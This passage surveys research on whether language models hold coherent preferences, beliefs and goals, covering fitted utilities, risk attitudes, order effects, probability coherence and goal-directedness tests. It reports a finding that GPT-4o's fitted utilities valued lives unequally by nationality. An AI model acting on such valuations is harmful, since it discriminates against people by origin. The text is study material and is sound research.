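The most widely discussed results came from comparing quantities. For outcomes such as saving N lives in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's curves implied that roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. These ratios are sensitive to small shifts in the logarithmic curves. If two countries have the same a, the ratio reaches ten when their values of b differ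 by 2.3a, which equals the utility gained by saving ten lives instead of one in the same country.

### The expected-utility test

A model could rank all 500 outcomes perfectly and still handle risk incoherently. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the comparisons, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. For example, if the fitted utilities of $0 and $100 are −1 and 1, the lottery's expected utility is 0. If its fitted utility is −0.3, the error is 0.3.

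The average error was smaller for models that were more capable, judging by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This was also true for "implicit" lotteries, where the prompt gives no probabilities, with a correlation of −0.68 between MMLU score and error. One implicit lottery was a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. Its utility should be an average over the possible Democratic winners.

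These results are more informative than the fit to the ranking. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method derives utilities from choices between lotteries, so an agent that satisfies the axioms automatically matches the expected-utility formula. Mazeika and colleagues instead derived utilities from how often a model picked one guaranteed outcome over another, so a lottery's utility need not equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This also makes a large error hard to interpret. It may mean that the model violates the axioms, or only that choice frequencies are a poor scale for utility. With implicit lotteries, the model's beliefs about who might win are a further source of error.

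### Risk and return

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures attitudes to risk more directly. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. They had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. The study assumes that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

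V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means greater aversion to risk.

For the seven open-weight models, the study estimates β with a linear regression of the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" on the differences between the portfolios. For the five proprietary models, it samples repeated answers and finds the β that makes the observed frequencies most likely. The prompts also present each pair in reverse order. If the logit of "A" is 3 higher than that of "B" in one order and 1 lower in the other, the portfolios account for a gap of 2, and being option A adds 1.

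All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. That difference can change which of two portfolios has the higher utility. For example, if one portfolio has a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, the riskier one has the higher utility at Qwen's β (8.8 against 5.6), but the safer one does at Ministral's (4.5 against 0.1).

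But Ministral's aversion to risk depended on the wording. Under each of two reworded prompts its β fell to 0.0043, low enough that it too would take the riskier portfolio. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the prompt presented the same figures as a compact table. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings, typing errors and different labels. Both findings can hold, because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high while close trade-offs change, and β depends on trade-offs.

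The study also scores each model on six diagnostics. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the listed labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c | 0.857–1.000 |
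| Continuity | A portfolio that gradually improves from worse than another to better passes a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The models did well on the four diagnostics about returns, risks and giving a valid answer, but badly on the two about irrelevant features of the menu. The failures can be large. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 on independence means the odds change by a factor of about 15 when a portfolio that nobody should want is added to the menu.

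The scores for reflexivity and independence partly reflect how decisive a model is, which makes them hard to compare between models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score, 0.836, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.33 between identical portfolios. But one unit of utility moved this model's logits by only 0.039, so the label affected its choice as much as roughly eight units of utility would, or about eight percentage points of return before the penalty for risk.

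### Option order and indifference

Some researchers take order effects as evidence that there is no preference to measure. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, listing the short-term option first in one prompt and second in another. For the Claude family, order mattered most at time horizons of 20 to 50 years. The paper argues that when a model's choice flips with the order or the labels, it is responding to the surface form of the prompt rather than expressing a preference.

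Mazeika and colleagues reply that order effects reflect indifference when the format forces models to choose. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But in both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. On pairs like the one with $3,000, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, which is how a random utility model represents indifference. Across many models, this averaging greatly improved predictions on held-out pairs.

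A simple bias towards "A" would also produce the improvement, so the improvement doesn't establish which account is correct. Suppose a model adds a bonus of 1 to the utility of whichever option comes first. Its answer will depend on order whenever the two utilities differ by less than 1, and averaging over the two orders will largely cancel the bonus. The portfolio experiments are consistent with both accounts. When one portfolio was better in both return and risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14 per cent of comparisons in which a higher return came with higher risk, and 42 per cent when the two portfolios had equal fitted utility.

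*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* argues that the position bias has no economic consequence because it affects models' choices only when the portfolios are identical. The 14 per cent figure, from the paper's own appendix, contradicts this. In those comparisons, the order of the list determined how much risk an investor would take. Letting models reason first did not help. In all four models tested with written reasoning, the position effect grew by a larger factor than the weight on expected return, and in one it also changed direction.

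A more direct test would offer a third answer, "no preference". If the constant "A" expresses indifference, the model should switch to the third answer on the pairs where its choice depends on order, and rarely use it elsewhere. Another test would change the options slightly. An agent that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,500 to the car. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for both sums, it would be treating the car as equal to each of them, although it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000, and no utility function allows this. That result would indicate that the model has no settled ranking of the car against these sums, and averaging the two orders would wrongly record this as indifference.

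### One ranking or several?

Random utility models assume one underlying ranking and treat departures from it as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model may instead draw on several rankings. A standard example from voting theory shows how this could make its overall preferences cyclic. Suppose the model uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but over many answers the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three.

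Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. In two tasks, which had correct answers, the models had to pick the city with the larger population or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they had to pick the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should hit. The researchers then tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, a model that picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should pick x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this by more than random sampling could explain, and the violations remained when the wording and order of the prompt were fixed.

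The test rules out a single ranking only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The formula then gives x over y 60 per cent of the time, y over z 92 per cent, and x over z only 69 per cent, although strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92. Some of the violations might therefore come from options whose utility is unusually uncertain. But a Thurstonian model cannot produce cycles, because the option with the higher mean is always the more likely choice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If these frequencies are accurate, no Thurstonian model can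 reproduce them.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes several rankings, and it often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. For Gemma 4 31B, the estimated number of rankings was one on the car dilemmas but about three on the jokes. On the dilemmas, it was nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and between two and three for humans. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the many authors and annotators behind the training data, who held incompatible values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for OLMo 3 7B was nearly five on the populations of cities, where the rankings are more likely to be different mistakes or ways of guessing. In simulations, the method was less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

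A single ranking has nevertheless held up well on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and political policies. These utilities predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, with an average of 94.4 per cent. This result is compatible with that of Chawla and colleagues, because Mazeika and colleagues' measure of accuracy depends only on which option a model picks more often, whereas Chawla and colleagues' test also depends on how much more often. A single ranking may therefore predict a model's usual choice but still give the wrong probabilities.

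### The model's preferences or its training text?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled each other more closely. They suspect that overlapping training data causes this, though they deny that the models merely parrot the data, since utilities have much more structure than isolated biases. But that structure could also come from the training text. If models answered each question by estimating which outcome people write about more favourably, their answers would be largely transitive. More capable models would also agree more closely, because they would estimate the same thing more accurately.

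Another of their experiments has the same weakness. They found that large models valued some situations as means to an end, such as working hard because it makes a promotion likelier. The pattern disappeared when they replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. An agent that valued hard work for its results would show this pattern, but so would a ranking copied from human writing, because people value hard work for that reason too.

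These rankings could still be preferences even if they came from text. People acquire many of their tastes from their surroundings, and we call those tastes preferences because they guide what people do. The more useful evidence therefore comes from outside the questionnaire. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a real success in prediction, though naming a favourite painting is still close to answering a questionnaire.

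Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted preferences motivate work. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese text, for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other LLMs judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The promised outcome could also affect quality, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no cause attached.

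The fitted utilities therefore predict these models' choices but not the quality of their work. The preferences may still be real. A conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity benefits, and the models may not have believed that the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

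Several tests could better separate preferences from regularities in text. Researchers could score each outcome by how favourably people write about it, and see whether the fitted utilities predict a model's behaviour better than those scores. They could use unfamiliar outcomes, such as sums in an invented currency whose value the prompt explains, so that familiar associations help little. They could also change a model's preferences by training and see how far the change spreads.

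Two experiments have begun to explore this last approach. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046 from its choices between new pairs of portfolios. This confirms that the method can detect a known preference, at least in the training format. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open-ended questions, however, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training.

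## Whether decisions follow from one underlying belief

An agent with consistent preferences can still make decisions that contradict its beliefs. For example, someone who wants to win money and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain tomorrow should not accept an even-money bet that it will rain. A rational agent's forecasts, bets and other decisions about an event must all fit a single degree of belief in that event.

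### Three instructions with the same threshold

Smolin and Wilder give LLMs three instructions for deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. For any given degree of belief that the patient has the disease, all three should lead to the same choice. The first is to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. The second is that failing to screen a patient who has the disease is twice as bad as screening one who does not. The third is a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

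If a false alarm costs 1, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of 2p. Screening is therefore cheaper when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive under exactly the same condition:

| Degree of belief | Expected cost of screening | Expected cost of not screening | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
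| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 33⅓% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

If a miss is penalised r times as heavily as a false alarm, or a bet can win r points or lose one, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder use ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

The three instructions are equivalent only for an agent that cares about the average payoff, since loss aversion would raise the threshold for accepting the bet. The payoffs must also matter to the agent. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that an LLM cannot receive its winnings and might not care about money if it could. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs tend to revert to their own preferences rather than adopt those a user specifies. A test of belief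 should therefore not assume that a model acts on the payoffs in its prompt.

### Two conditions on a reported belief

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derive two conditions that avoid this assumption. They consider a broad class of nearly rational agents, which choose actions at random with probabilities q that maximize

Σ qₐ · EU(a) − C(q), summed over the actions a,

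where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's beliefs, and C is a strictly convex function that penalizes some sets of probabilities more than others. For example, C can penalize departures from a default policy. Random utility models, including the softmax, belong to this class.

One condition, *sufficiency*, requires that an agent's action give no further information about the true state once we know the agent's belief. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients and recommends treatment for 50 of them. If 20 of the treated patients have the disease but only 10 of the others do, the decisions distinguish the sick from the healthy better than the reports do, so the model must be using information that it left out of its reports.

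The other condition, *monotone choice*, requires the agent's choices to shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if an event happens as its belief in that event rises. With only two actions, this means that the probability of screening a patient can't fall as the belief in disease rises. Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy, since an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes it.

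Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that can be tested from reports, actions and true states without knowing the agent's utilities. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that really held the reported belief would produce the same data (for this direction of the proof, C need only be convex). Passing doesn't prove sincerity because, as they note, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

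One study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task. The models reported a probability of disease in one conversation and either chose a diagnosis or deferred in another. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of sufficiency, which requires that the decision add no information about the disease beyond the reported probability, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the report reduced the average squared error in predicting the disease by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. Choices were clearly monotone, shifting in a consistent direction as the belief rose, in nine combinations and clearly not in one, Llama on children with fever. The other six were consistent with a weaker form of the condition, in which choices need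 not shift every time the belief rises.

### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

A model's reported probability is only one of its outputs, and training may have distorted it. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat belief as a hidden quantity that affects many outputs, each with some noise. This *latent belief*, z, is a single number between 0 and 1 for each case.

They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model decided whether real participants in a US health survey should be screened for kidney disease. In the social domain, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and decided whether to vote against a particular player. In the scientific domain, it read descriptions of social science experiments and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average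 result.

Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range of probabilities and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these set no threshold, and the remaining 12 expressed the four thresholds in each of the three ways. For a yes-or-no decision j, the model assumes

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

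Here aⱼ = 1 means that the LLM says yes, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. (The logits in a network's output are a different quantity.) The LLM's threshold for a decision is the value of z at which it says yes half the time, where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. βⱼ determines how sharply its choices change around that threshold. For instance, with a threshold of one third and β = 3, it says yes 11 per cent of the time when z is 20 per cent and 89 per cent of the time when z is 50 per cent. With β = 1, the figures are 33 and 67 per cent.

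The numerical report follows a beta distribution with mean z, which ties the scale of z to probability. The model treats the 16 answers as independent given z, so any connection between a forecast and a bet on the same patient must come from z. This assumption is a version of sufficiency. Requiring every βⱼ to be positive enforces monotone choice.

### Could one number encode any behaviour?

One might object that a single number can describe any set of decisions if the rule for reading it is flexible enough. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of answers. If we gave each pattern its own value of z, z would reproduce every answer, even if the LLM had answered at random. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder raises the same worry about belief-based explanations of behaviour in general, and concludes that they are useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent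 would do.

The restrictions on the formula rule out such codes. Because every βⱼ is positive, each decision can switch only from no to yes as z rises. Without noise, 13 decisions with fixed thresholds could then produce at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns. Suppose an LLM accepted a 2:1 bet on patient A but not on patient B, then screened B but not A when told to screen above 33.3 per cent. Those answers would fit the formula only as noise. Smolin and Wilder also use z to predict answers that they did not use to infer it, and a code that merely memorized answers would not help predict these.

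They then tested two more flexible versions to see whether the simple formula missed anything. One allowed a curved relationship between z and each answer, and the other gave each case two latent numbers instead of one. Neither noticeably improved the predictions. If the models' caution had varied from patient to patient independently of their belief about how likely the disease was, a second number should have helped.

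### How well the latent belief predicts answers

Smolin and Wilder ran the main test on the fifth of the cases they had kept out of the fitting. For each case, they inferred z from the three likelihood reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order and is 0.5 for random guessing.

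For highly capable models, concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, broadly in line with a general ranking of model capability. The relationship between belief and choice was also sharper in more capable models. Weak models became only gradually more likely to say yes as z rose, while strong models nearly switched from no to yes at a threshold.

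A high score in this test doesn't mean that a model follows its instructions. Since the fitting estimates a separate threshold for each prompt, a model that screened everybody above 20 per cent, regardless of the threshold in the prompt, could still score well. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test with the formula

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)],

where τⱼ is the threshold that the instruction implies, and α and β are the same for all three framings. They fitted the formula to two framings and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions for weaker models were much worse than in the original test. Stronger models thus seem to apply one belief in a similar way across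 framings and domains, whereas an observer of a weaker model has to learn how it responds to each kind of prompt.

The estimated thresholds show a similar pattern. Those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were close to the instructed values, while those of the less capable Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for taking an equivalent action. A model that states a probability of 60 per cent but rejects a 2:1 bet may therefore still be acting on one belief, if it consistently sets a higher threshold for bets. The formula can't show whether the higher threshold comes from aversion to loss or from a failure to work out what the odds imply.

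For the best models, the numerical report alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of the answers to all the other prompts combined. In these settings, asking a strong model how likely something is gives a good measure of the belief that fits its decisions.

Each of the 16 prompts asked the LLM to reason before answering, so a strong model could write down an estimate each time and compare it with the threshold. Its answers would then be coherent because it repeated the same explicit calculation. It might not do this in a task where nobody mentions probabilities or payoffs. All the events were also binary, and every case required a single decision. A doctor choosing among five diseases, or planning a series of tests, needs beliefs about many related events, which one number cannot represent.

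High scores also don't imply that the beliefs are accurate, because the predictions are of the LLM's own answers. A model with the belief that kidney disease never affects old people could be perfectly predictable and still miss most of the patients who need screening. Smolin and Wilder use the true outcomes only in a separate check of sufficiency, which tests whether decisions carry information about the truth beyond the latent belief. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5 per cent of the outcome's base rate. This figure is not comparable with the 5 per cent that Yamin and colleagues report, partly because the estimate of z uses all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

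### Stated probabilities that do not add up

Studies of probabilities for related events give a less favourable picture. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The rules of probability require that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

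The models' answers violated such identities in the same systematic ways as people's do. Larger models came closer to satisfying them, but none did so exactly.

An agent that bets according to such probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose it puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, of cold without rain at 26 per cent, and of rain or cold at 66 per cent. The agent buys two tickets from a bookmaker, paying 0.50 for one that pays out 1 if it rains and 0.26 for one that pays out 1 if it is cold without rain. It then sells the bookmaker, for 0.66, a ticket that pays out 1 if it is rainy or cold. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent loses 0.10. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*, and *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts that language models are vulnerable to them.

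These violations could occur even if the underlying beliefs were coherent. Zhu and Griffiths propose that LLMs resemble the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement in which the mind draws N samples from an underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior that pulls every answer towards one half. The average report is then

(N · θ + b) / (N + 2b),

where b is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and b = 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying beliefs of 50, 20 and 70 per cent, which add up correctly, produce the reports of 50, 26 and 66 per cent in the example. Each report still rises with the belief behind it, so decisions about any one of the events could fit its latent belief very well.

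The underlying beliefs might also be incoherent across events. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of disease. It also puts the chance at 30 per cent if the patient smokes and 10 per cent if not, with a 25 per cent chance that the patient smokes. These answers imply a chance of 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 per cent, rather than 20. But if the model screens, bets and forecasts as though the chance were 20 per cent, a single belief explains all three. Smolin and Wilder would find the model coherent because they don't ask it about smoking.

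Yamin and colleagues found this combination in practice. They applied the same rule, the law of total probability, to the models that had taken their decision tests. The errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on true probabilities, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. The problem persists in more recent models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. Persistent incoherence was also a sign that an answer was wrong. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities elicited in separate conversations often violated the axioms, although those of stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Some of that improvement may occur because the model can see its earlier answers and adjust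 later ones to match.

### Updating beliefs and betting on them

Coherence also requires beliefs to change with evidence according to Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior odds of an event by how much more likely the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of diabetes, or odds of 1 to 4, and a test result is three times as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it, the odds become 3 to 4 and the chance 43 per cent.

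Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models part of a patient's record and asked how likely the patient was to have diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new evidence was with and without diabetes, and used these answers and the first estimate to calculate what the second should be under Bayes's rule. The mean squared difference between the calculated and actual second estimates was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a constant gap of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information.

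These models had to answer with a single character and could not reason first, so the result may be weak evidence of how the same models behave when they can reason. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem.

Following Bayes's rule more closely does not always improve an LLM's performance. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for an LLM to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic, which often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the LLMs' probabilistic models of the world are wrong. For example, if an LLM greatly overestimates how much more common a symptom is among the sick than among the healthy,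 applying Bayes's rule exactly will carry that error into its diagnosis, whereas a cruder method might reduce it.

Pal and colleagues' betting experiment conflicts more directly with the claim that one belief governs decisions. They asked the same seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent probability should bet on it if the market odds imply 50 per cent. In every condition, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss, so they did not simply misunderstand betting.

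The market odds may have changed the models' beliefs. The prompt described the market as fair, and a model that had said 70 per cent might reasonably have moved towards 50 after seeing the price. If it moved all the way, neither side of the bet would look better and its choice would be arbitrary. This could explain many mismatches, but not why a model would bet against its stated belief most of the time. Smolin and Wilder's bets involved no market price and no choice of stake. They also tested several newer models, and the weaker models in their study were less coherent too. Repeating the Metaculus experiment with current models, and asking for their probabilities again after they see the odds, would help separate these explanations.

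### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A forecast and a bet may also be inconsistent because the model's belief changed between them. LLMs generate their reasoning partly at random, so two runs on the same case can use different evidence and reach different conclusions. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probability reports after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation among reports on the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

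These differences also affected decisions. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Other answers given after the same piece of reasoning were usually better predictors of an answer than answers given after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers given after a different piece still helped somewhat, presumably because both runs used the same weights and facts. Anyone who wants to predict an LLM's next decision should therefore ask for its probability in the same conversation, after it has reasoned about the case. But asking may influence the decision, which is why Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations.

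A rational reasoner can change its mind while thinking, because working through the evidence can reveal something it had missed. But if it is coherent, it cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. If it expects its confidence to be 40 per cent on average after more thought, its confidence should already be 40 per cent. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests a version of it by having LLMs answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. Those answers add no outside evidence, yet the models' probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

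*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had an LLM repeatedly choose between cooperating with an opponent and defecting, and used a probe to track its belief about the opponent's strategy as it reasoned. The model's final action correlated with both the content of that belief and how early the belief settled. However, the model could play well without a correct belief. Against an opponent that moved at random, the probe indicated the right strategy only 26 per cent of the time, but the model played the best move with a probability of 87 per cent, because constant defection is a safe response to an unknown opponent. The same tendency to defect worked badly against an opponent that punishes a single defection for the rest of the game.

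*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) inserted the models' internal beliefs about their opponents into the prompt. This strongly influenced their choices but did not consistently improve their results, partly because some models were biased towards particular answer letters. These models were unlikely to choose the best action when it was labelled with a different letter, even if their beliefs clearly favoured it.

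## How well models pursue a goal they are given

Suppose a company asks an LLM to find the cheapest supplier of a part, and the LLM picks one that charges 10 per cent more than the best offer. The LLM may have been unable to understand some of the price lists, or it may have been able to read all twenty but stopped after three. The company overpays by the same amount either way, so ability is a confounder when we use results to judge how well a model pursues a goal. The distinction matters for prediction because a more insistent prompt might get the model to read more lists but not help it understand them.

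### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test each skill that a task requires on its own, work out what result the model would get if it used those skills fully, and compare this with its actual result. In their formula,

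GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π*)] − E[R(π₀)]).

Here π is the model's policy, R is the total reward it earns, and E[ ] is an average. The policy π₀ acts at random, and the maximum is over all policies π* with the same level of the relevant skills as the model. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the skill tests underestimated the model's skills.

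In a constructed example, two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks. The blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall, but the models only have noisy measurements. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm tall, so choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. Model A measures well. Given its skills, it should build the 17 cm tower 90 per cent of the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 16.9 cm. It actually builds the 17 cm tower 70 per cent of the time, the 16 cm tower 20 per cent and the 15 cm tower 10 per cent, for an average of 16.6 cm. Model B measures badly, so its expected average is only 16.6 cm, and it achieves that.

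| | Random baseline | Predicted from skills | Actual | Regret | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.0 cm | 16.9 cm | 16.6 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| Model B | 16.0 cm | 16.6 cm | 16.6 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.00 |

A model can thus be highly goal-directed and still have substantial regret, while the theorems about causal knowledge assume low regret. The score is also sensitive to errors in the skill tests when skill makes little difference to the result. For example, if model A's predicted height were 16.8 cm instead of 16.9 cm, its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

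### Building towers from noisy measurements

Everitt's group used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, with a random error whose standard deviation was 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
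| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random changes to 20 per cent of actions and frequent irrelevant text | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

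To predict the result for Information Gathering, a simulation adds errors to the true block heights, sampling from the errors the model made in the height-estimation test. It then picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records the true height of their tower. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

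Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were too small to be certain. No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but these two had very high goal-directedness there because they did about as well as their skills predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

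The clearest shortfall was that every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. The formula doesn't penalize taking fewer measurements because it scores the tower, not the number of measurements.

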